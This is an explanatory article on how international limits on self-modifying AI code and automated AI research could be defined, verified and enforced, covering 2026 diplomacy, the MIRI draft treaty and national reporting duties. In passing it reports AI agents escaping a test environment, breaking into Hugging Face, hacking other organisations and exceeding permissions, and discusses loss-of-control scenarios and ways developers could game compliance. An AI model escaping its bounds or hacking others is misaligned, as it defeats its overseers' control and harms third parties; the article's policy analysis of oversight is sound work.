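# Verifying and enforcing international limits on self-modifying AI code

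## What the limits would cover and where diplomacy stands

International limits on self-modifying AI code would be rules between states that ban, cap or monitor the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. No such limits are in force. The proposals combine two older ideas: recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor, and arms control, in which states let outsiders check that they are keeping their promises. During 2026, campaigners and more than twenty national leaders asked for international oversight of the most capable AI systems. The United States and China agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but they made no commitments that an inspector could check.

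### What AI systems modify

The phrase "self-modifying code" suggests a program that rewrites itself while it runs, and such programs exist. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly edited its own source code and kept the versions that did better on programming tests. Its score on one common test rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Even this agent changed only its tools, its instructions and the order in which it tried things, while the language model at its centre stayed the same.

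Ordinarily, an AI agent modifies the code that will train its successor. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training software sets by processing huge amounts of data. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make the next training run cheaper. The agent reads the existing training code, writes a change, starts a small trial run and compares the result with the old version. If the change helps, the agent proposes it, and a person or another AI system approves it. The agent's own weights stay the same, and its successor benefits weeks or months later. For example, Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations in Gemini's training and had cut the training time by 1 per cent.

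"Self-modifying AI code" means code, training methods or experiments that an AI system writes or changes and that are used to build that system or its successors. Automated AI research is broader, covering AI research and engineering that AI systems do with varying amounts of human direction. Limits on this work are hard to write because it looks like normal software development. For example, the same forty lines of code can reduce a company's electricity bill and also be one step in a cycle of self-improvement.

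### From Good's argument to the laboratories

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

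Good's argument depends on each gain in capability producing a large enough gain in the ability to design the next system. Good passed over this assumption quickly, and the philosopher David Chalmers drew it out in 2010. If the first round of self-improvement makes a system 10 per cent better, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent, however many rounds follow. If every round yields 10 per cent, growth is exponential. If the rounds also get shorter as the systems improve, growth is faster than exponential.

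For half a century nobody could test any of this, but by 2026 the laboratories were reporting parts of it as routine. In June, Anthropic wrote in "When AI builds itself" that its model Claude was producing most of the code that the company merged. In September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of a few days, with people still setting the priorities. These are the companies' own measurements of how much of the work AI systems do. How much faster the next model arrives as a result is harder to measure.

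### Whether self-improvement warrants limits

People who want limits think automated research could lead to a loss of control. If AI systems do most of the research, the work can move faster than people can check it. A flaw in one system, such as a tendency to get round its instructions, can then pass into the next through training methods the first system wrote, and the later system may hide it better. VOA reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. The Straits Times, in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, reported that a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the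 chance of this above 10 per cent.

Those are judgements made without data on a runaway cycle, because none has happened. The people making them do have a series of incidents to draw on. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software; Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents sometimes leave the bounds their developers set, but they provide little evidence about how fast AI systems can improve one another.

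Skeptics question the premise for different reasons. In "AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve" (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that an AI system with its own goals would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable successor, which might not share its goals and might be strong enough to override them. In his view, a prudent AI would hold back until someone worked out how to make a new system reliably keep an old one's goals. The argument is narrower than the title suggests because it concerns an AI that chooses for itself whether to improve. In AI laboratories in 2026, people make that choice, and an agent that speeds up a training run is doing what they asked. The argument also offers no reassurance if AI systems solve the problem of passing on goals before people do.

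Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and artist who writes for Tech Policy Press, asked in a 2025 essay why policymakers behave as if human-level AI were close when most researchers in the field do not believe it is. He cited a survey in which about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. On this view, talk of imminent superintelligence serves the companies building it and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The survey is weaker evidence now because it predates the automated research of 2026. The point about companies' interests holds up better, since the firms that report how much of their research is automated are also raising money on the strength of that automation.

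Another, simpler reason for doubt is that research needs chips, electricity and experiments that take time to run. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster still has to wait for the training run to finish. These bottlenecks would put the real world closer to the levelling-off case above than to the explosion.

The disagreement over the runaway cycle affects what limits states might accept, but it doesn't settle whether they should act. Someone who gives the cycle a one-in-ten chance may want a ban, while even someone who thinks it is a fantasy could accept a duty to report how much research AI systems are doing. Reporting would be far less burdensome than a ban and would produce some of the evidence both sides lack.

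### The vocabulary of checking

Most of the terms come from arms control. A declaration is a formal statement of what a state or company has. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, each member state gives the treaty's organisation a list of its plants that make certain chemicals. An inspection is a visit to check whether the declaration is true. The organisation's inspectors go to one of those plants and compare its equipment and records with the list. Verification is the whole process of judging whether the other parties comply, and it usually draws on several kinds of evidence. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles, inspected each other's bases and watched from satellites.

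Breakout time is the time between a decision to violate an agreement and the point at which others can no longer prevent the result. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so that other states would have time to notice and react. The time to detect a violation plus the time to respond must be shorter than the breakout time. If inspectors need three months to notice and governments need six to act, a breakout time of a year leaves three months to spare, while eight months is one month too short. Nobody knows the breakout time for automated AI research.

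In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a model agreement (the MIRI draft). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips, and bans or monitors research that could get round the cap. No government has adopted the draft, but it contains treaty language for many of the provisions that a limit on automated research would need, including inspections.

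### The calls of September 2026

In September 2026, three civil-society organisations, AI Safety Connect, the French centre CeSIA and The Future Society, called for limits on recursive self-improvement itself. On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a broader and softer appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. The first 22 signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

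The leaders want companies to test models before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to explore a new institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

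That last request comes closest to an international audit body, but it asks only that the idea be explored. The statement is not binding, and as the Hindustan Times observed in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and starts no testing regime. It also doesn't mention recursive self-improvement or ask anyone to slow down. The emphasis on testing before deployment leaves another gap, because a developer can use a new model in its own research long before releasing it. A check at release would come after the activity that the campaigners worry about.

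The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the statement when The Jakarta Post published *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Their absence matters more than the statement's wording because a limit would chiefly bind companies and laboratories in the United States and China. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the statement, which remains open to other leaders.

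A week later the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked for more. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, its policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), called the leaders' proposals excellent first steps. He cited Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who had urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until the research to make it safe has been done. Brakel added that governments should not give the companies a liability shield in exchange for letting inspectors in. He also said governments should fund hardware verification (technology that checks what AI chips are doing) so that a later deal could include both China and the United States. By asking for this funding, he in effect conceded that the tools for such a deal are not ready.

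### Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of a dialogue on AI in New York in September, and China's commerce ministry placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for the technology, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

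According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, the dialogue and the channel include no verification or enforcement and restrain neither country's development of AI, so they are not arms control. They are confidence-building measures, the voluntary arrangements rivals use to lower the risk of an accidental war. Such measures have a respectable record. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and Barack Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. But these arrangements are also easy to leave. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing data on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The channel's use for limits on automated research is narrow. Through it, one government might learn about an accident in the other country's laboratories,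 but it would not learn how those laboratories build their next models.

US and Chinese leaders spoke warmly of cooperation on AI in November. On the 10th, Bessent said the dialogue would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that the two favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, if the market-news site BigGo Finance reported him correctly in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had also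 agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and TechRadar found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had said how anyone would monitor it.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"). It is unclear whether it took place and, if so, what it produced. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be more concrete than anything the governments have announced, but like the leaders' statement, it would not cover what happens after release.

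The US government openly opposes slowing AI development. Trump vowed in September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and in November he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. In the same period, he called it "almost completely good" but granted that "we have to watch it". This position is hard to reconcile with an international audit body that has a right to enter American companies. Washington might more readily accept a bilateral arrangement that it could present as a way to watch a rival.

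Beijing resists limits more quietly. Chinese officials endorse human control in nearly every statement, but no account of the September and November summits reports Xi offering to slow development. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that the system should be "fair and equitable" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China's current five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. War on the Rocks gives reasons why both governments would balk at a real limit: AI has both civilian and military uses, cheating is hard to detect, states dislike disclosing their capabilities, and nobody knows how large the military advantage will be.

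The dispute over chips makes an agreement even harder to reach. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States again tightened China's access to advanced AI processors, extending the restrictions to Chinese organisations that rent computing power in data centres abroad. To verify limits through hardware, each side would have to show the other how many chips it has and where they are. A government whose rival is trying to keep it short of chips has an obvious reason to refuse. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' view that the new curbs would test the détente. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expected to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

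## Writing a limit that inspectors can check

Inspectors can read code, logs and accounts and can question staff, but they cannot directly observe a cycle of self-improvement. A limit therefore has to refer to something that leaves a trace. It could refer to the topic of the research, how much of the work an AI system does alone, how much computing AI-directed experiments use, or the resulting speed-up in progress.

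An example shows the differences. Suppose an AI agent at a large developer proposes and tests a change that cuts the cost of training by 20 per cent. An engineer reads the agent's summary and approves the change after one minute, and the agent merges it into the code that will train the next model. Five changes of this size in a row would cut the cost to about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which is roughly a normal year's progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the MIRI draft, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year.

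### Limits on a research topic

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research by topic. Its list of restricted research includes:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would greatly raise its capability or "dramatically reduce" the computing it needs;
- training methods that would work outside monitored sites or get round the draft's caps on training runs;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
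- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general capabilities. A division of the draft's audit body classifies restricted research as banned or controlled. States must prevent banned research and may not fund, teach or publish it. They must monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review.

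Article VIII applies equally to work done by people and by AI systems, so inspectors reading code changes, experiment plans and internal papers would not have to establish who wrote them. They would still have to decide whether a 20 per cent saving in computing is "dramatic". One such saving probably isn't, but five together amount to a year of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Nine savings of 20 per cent would cut it by slightly more.

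A developer could comply in form by splitting a large gain into small ones and judging each separately. It could also present the research as work on a permitted application, since a cheaper way to train a drug-discovery model may also work for a general model. A cumulative limit, such as cutting training costs by no more than half in any twelve months, would address the splitting. But it would require a common way to measure savings, and a saving in a small trial may not hold up in a full training run.

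The topic approach would cover much ordinary work, including engineering to reduce electricity bills and university courses on efficient training. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Their main legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts information about making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. But whether this is constitutional remains unresolved, because the government dropped its 1979 case against The Progressive, which had planned to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb.

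The MIRI draft also has a simpler rule for medium-sized training runs. Developers would have to show inspectors their code beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. If the 20 per cent change isn't on the list, the developer can't use it, no matter who found it or how long the engineer spent on it. Inspectors would compare the code with the list, which is much easier than judging the purpose of a research project. The drawback is that every new technique is illegal until someone approves it. The list also covers only declared training runs, so the developer would still know about the saving and could use it in a secret run.

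### Limits on autonomy

The campaigners fear research that runs without people, so a limit could instead restrict how much AI systems do on their own. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, repeats three terms for levels of human involvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each update. A human-on-the-loop system improves itself while people oversee it and control what goes into use. A closed-loop system operates without human intervention.

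In September 2026, researchers in China posted a finer scale, with five levels, in a paper that had not been peer reviewed. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people largely lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it improves how it improves itself.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Work at this level, the fourth on Anthropic's own scale, still has human supervision. An index of this kind could be included in treaty declarations, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an audit body would need to rate a sample of the same tasks independently.

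Other groups are trying to decide where on such scales the danger starts. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the think tank RAND classify the relevant activity in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, and report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A ban on either would require little change from developers today, which might make it easy to sign, but it would not restrict the way AI is now used in research.

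To check a limit on autonomy, inspectors would look at the records of the software that stores a developer's code. These can show who or what wrote a change, which tests it passed, who approved it and when. Inspectors would also check whether the agent's permissions let it merge a change without a person's approval.

The 20 per cent change formally passes these checks, because a person reviewed the individual update and the system was therefore human-in-the-loop. Yet an engineer can hardly check a change to training code in one minute, and in practice the agent was running the process. On the Chinese scale, the rating depends on who set the task. The forty lines of code would belong near the bottom if the engineer had asked for a cheaper training run, since the agent would then have been carrying out an improvement that a person wanted. They would belong higher up if the agent itself had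 identified training cost as a weakness.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep approvals short. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Inspectors could pick approved changes at random and ask the reviewers to explain them. This would be more useful than a treaty's minimum review time, because an engineer can leave a window open for twenty minutes without reading it. Inspectors could also check how often reviewers reject changes, since someone who approves three hundred a week and rejects none is probably not reviewing them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point that anyone who describes such a system must specify how much humans are involved and where.

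Developers could also comply in form only by grading their own systems. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots, places its own system at the first three levels of the Chinese scale and disclaims the fifth. Self-grading is harmless in a research paper, but a developer facing a ban at level four would have an incentive to rate its systems no higher than three.

A limit on autonomy would also cover systems that pose little danger, such as customer-service agents that learn from their mistakes. Live Science described an experiment in which a system called A-Evolve-Training worked on a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used the results to adjust later experiments. The process was fairly autonomous, but the improvement on a benchmark was modest. There is also no obvious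 place to set the limit. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the Chinese paper describes a gradual handover with no single moment at which people stop being involved.

### Limits on computing for AI-directed experiments

A cap on computing at least sets a numerical limit. For example, states could agree that AI systems may direct no more than 5 per cent of the computing a developer spends on research. Inspectors would read the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. These logs can record who or what started each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran. Inspectors could then compare the totals with hardware records.

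Nobody outside the companies knows what a sensible cap on computing for AI-directed experiments would be. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting from AI laboratories or the leading hardware vendors on how much computing these experiments use, so states would have to require reporting for a while before they could choose a cap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures that the reports could include, such as the capital share of research spending, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' intentions. The capital share would tend to rise if machines replaced researchers, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips, so inspectors would need to see it alongside the figures on researchers' time.

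The cap would miss the 20 per cent change. Suppose the agent's trials used 2,000 chip-hours and the next model would otherwise need 20 million. That is a ten-thousandth of the total, but the change would save 4 million chip-hours. An agent that finds good ideas with little computing would stay far below any plausible cap, while one that wastes computing would hit it. The cap would also catch routine automated searches for good training settings, and safety tests that AI agents run on new models.

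If the rule depended on who starts a job, a developer could easily follow its wording while defeating its purpose. The agent could write a list of fifty experiments and an engineer could press the button. The rule would have to depend on who chose the experiments, so inspectors would again face the problem of measuring autonomy.

A larger gap is that a cap on experiments would miss inference, the running of finished models. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, points out that AI systems do much of their research work through inference. They use it to write code, design experiments and analyse results. Scher and colleagues warned that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. They found some reassurance in the fact that the models of August 2025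 did not obviously seem capable of advancing such research substantially, but the companies' claims of 2026 make that reassurance hard to maintain.

### Limits on the speed of progress

A limit on the speed of AI progress would come closest to addressing the campaigners' worry. It might forbid a developer to let AI systems more than double its rate of progress compared with some earlier period. Inspectors would track test scores over time, or the computing power needed to reach a fixed score.

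A limit on AI "progress" is ambiguous. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a forum post, distinguishes faster research labour from faster AI progress overall, and the two can differ widely. If coding takes up 60 per cent of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the coding now takes 6 per cent of the original time and everything else still takes 40 per cent. The whole project therefore finishes about twice as fast, and a treaty would have to state whether it counts this as a tenfold or a twofold speed-up.

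The cause of a speed-up is also hard to establish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Critics whom Ball cites replied that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster. Surveying staff doesn't settle the question, because it is hard to get calibrated answers, according to earlier METR research cited in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report by Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is not enough to measure automated AI research, and notes that most of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

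To assess the 20 per cent change, inspectors would have to know what would have happened without the agent, which logs don't record. The agent gained the company a month if an engineer would have found the same saving a month later, and much more if nobody would have found it for two years. A developer could also break a limit on speed without any help from AI, by hiring better researchers or through a human discovery on the scale of the transformer.

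A developer could appear to comply with a limit on the speed of progress by keeping its best models out of the official tests, choosing an unusually fast period as the baseline, or crediting its gains to new chips. Even if the developer measured honestly, the results would come only after the progress had happened. Speed would work better as a trigger for inspection. A sudden rise would entitle inspectors to look more closely at how a developer works, but would not itself count as a violation.

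### Weak and strong recursion

Ball's larger objection is that broad limits would punish a normal way of making things. In Hyperdimensional, he defines "weak recursion" as a technology being a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Railways carried the materials for building more railways, and programmers use software to write software. Under "strong recursion", a technology would plan and develop its successor autonomously, which has never happened as far as he knows. He accepts METR's study of Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of the strong kind, because he suspects people specified the tasks on which the models improved.

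He supports laws that keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", but he opposes a ban on using AI in AI research. Companies use AI to monitor their agents for misbehaviour, defend their networks and study how models work. A ban would take these tools away and give up possible advances in medicine and materials. He would instead require the largest companies to bring in outside evaluators, disclose worrying incidents, maintain rigorous cybersecurity, be open about their safety practices and be audited on whether they follow them. His employer is among the companies a broad ban would hurt most, but that doesn't affect whether his point about safety research is right.

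The objection to a narrow limit is that it is harder to verify. If a rule bans unapproved training methods, finding one in the code is evidence of a violation, but if the rule bans strong recursion, the same code may be legal or illegal depending on how much the engineer understood during that one minute. Negotiators have often preferred crude numbers for this reason. The United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons in 1974, and Scher and colleagues argue that such caps prevent disputes over what qualitative language means. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but they settle for a cap on computing because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training.

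A ban on strong recursion alone might also come too late. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticised the company's argument for leaving out the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before it is fully automated. Ball himself thinks that over the next year or so, weak recursion could bring the fastest rise in capabilities so far, with more risk in fields such as cryptography and biomedicine.

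Both sides are partly right, so a treaty could require broad reporting but ban only a narrow set of practices. Developers would record who set each task, what the agent changed, how much computing the tests used and who approved the result. The ban would cover agents that set their own research agenda or merge changes to training code without a real human check. The 20 per cent change would then be legal but recorded, and inspectors could spot a one-minute approval in the records. The developer would have to show that its reviewers understand what they approve. Most AI-assisted research would continue, so this wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants it to stop.

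### Who may change the definitions

Any definition would soon be outdated. Under the MIRI draft, each member state sends a representative to the Research Controls division, which interprets the terms and can move the boundary between banned and controlled research. The head of the audit body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China are the Council's first members, and each has a veto.

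Thirty days is short enough to keep up with ordinary progress. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, it falls by about 9 per cent in thirty days. The emergency power matters more when a new method makes the old definition useless within weeks. The veto is the weak point, because if an American or Chinese developer had just discovered the method, its government could let the stricter definition lapse on the thirty-first day.

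Larger changes need an amendment, which takes effect when the Council's members all agree. Other states can recommend amendments but can't force a vote. The draft adds a review conference every three years, compared with every five under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members have never amended. Quick changes could outlaw a project that was legal when it began, so the parties would need a rule for work already under way.

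### What would end the limit

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and the creation of a single, globally monitored AI project. Inspectors would probably find most of these conditions hard to certify.

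Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early. Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement and found that more accurate conditions are usually harder to verify. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't indicate whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is the most accurate condition, but it is harder to verify. A period without serious incidents is easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause one.

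Passing a test can also give false assurance. Finke describes an exercise in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had made passing the closed test the condition for relaxing its limit, states would have relaxed it by relying on a defence that failed within days.

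Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke's proposal is meant for a cap on training runs, and it depends heavily on whether limits on research hold during the agreement. If those limits failed and efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a training run of the same size after five years would achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today.

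The two proposals also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties. The longer notice would give the remaining members more time to react, but Finke warns that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to cheat.

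## Building national monitoring of algorithm development

An international audit body would get most of its information from national authorities, because only a state can force the companies on its territory to open their records. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state already has a national authority that collects data from chemical companies and files the declarations. No state has an equivalent for automated AI research, although several laws and a growing number of bills cover parts of this work.

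### The duties of a national authority

Article IX of the MIRI draft, reproduced on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes each state's agency responsible for keeping in touch with people who work close to restricted research and telling them what the restrictions cover. The agency must also penalise violations and run secure infrastructure for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. These duties suit a ban on a research topic, but checking how much research AI systems do would also require a register of developers and regular reports from them, neither of which the article lists.

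National monitoring starts with finding the developers. Most American proposals identify them by size. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind a bill that Anthropic drafted would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A size test is easy to apply, but it misses small teams. The agent in the earlier example found its 20 per cent saving with 2,000 chip-hours of trials, which would cost $6,000 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The MIRI draft would reach small teams because its agency looks for people by research topic, which requires knowing a whole research community.

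Next, the authority has to register or license the developers. A register shows who is doing the work, and a licence is something the authority can revoke. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create the first federal register of large frontier developers and make them disclose their owners, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Trump administration has ruled out going further for now. Its executive order of 2 June sets up voluntary testing and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported.

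An authority that has no licence to withdraw may have to persuade a court to intervene. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, so a cheaper training method would not meet the test.

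Once the authority knows who the developers are, it has to require regular reports on automated research. It also has to prepare for accidental discoveries. For example, a drug-discovery team might find that its new training method would cut the cost of training a general model by two thirds. The team would need a way to report the method to the authority without publishing it, and the authority would have to find every copy, including those in an AI agent's logs.

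Under Article IX, the report then goes to the audit body's Research Controls division, where each member state has a representative. An American company would in effect be giving a valuable secret to Chinese officials, and vice versa. The article also provides no immunity for people who report promptly. A team that fears punishment and the loss of its secret may well keep quiet, so a state would probably have to grant immunity and at first tell the division only how large the effect is.

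The draft calls for penalties that are proportionate but large enough to deter, and it leaves the amounts to each state. Among existing laws, California's frontier AI law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the Californian one. Even this may not deter a company that expects to reach superintelligence first. The notes to the MIRI draft raise the possibility of treating a researcher's deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

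### The contents of a useful report

A useful report would cover at least the share of research that AI systems lead, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, the changes developers merge without human review, and any incidents.

The share of research done by AI systems depends on whether it is measured in tasks or in the hours people would need to do them. Suppose AI systems complete 900 tasks that would each take a person one hour, and people complete 100 tasks that take thirteen and a half hours each. The AI systems have done 90 per cent of the tasks but 40 per cent of the work in hours (900 of 2,250). A developer should report both figures and explain how it calculated them. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from August 2026, would let federal evaluators request estimates of the work done without human review and the methods behind those estimates, according to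 MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

A developer would count the computing used for experiments that people designed separately from the computing used for those that AI systems designed, and would also count the inference its agents used to write code and analyse results. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends publishing a similar ratio. It also wants companies to disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. A widening gap would be an early sign that a company was keeping a strong research agent for itself.

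A count of unreviewed changes would miss the 20 per cent saving, because an engineer approved it after a one-minute review. The report should therefore also include the share of changes that reviewers reject. It should count changes to training code separately, because ten unreviewed changes there could matter a great deal to a treaty and would be hard to notice in a total that included ten thousand irrelevant changes to the company's website.

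Incidents should include break-ins as well as agents that exceed their permissions. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who took one over could subtly influence the development of later systems. The authority would want to know about an attempt even if it caused no visible harm.

None of these figures has an agreed definition yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed a proposed federal framework, warned that neither metrics for recursive self-improvement nor a system of certified assessors exists. Building both will take years. In the meantime, an authority could accept each developer's own definitions if the developer kept them constant. The authority could then track trends within each company but not compare companies.

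### What the law requires at the end of 2026

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, as Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin wrote in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no reporting deadlines and doesn't require anyone to inform a regulator.

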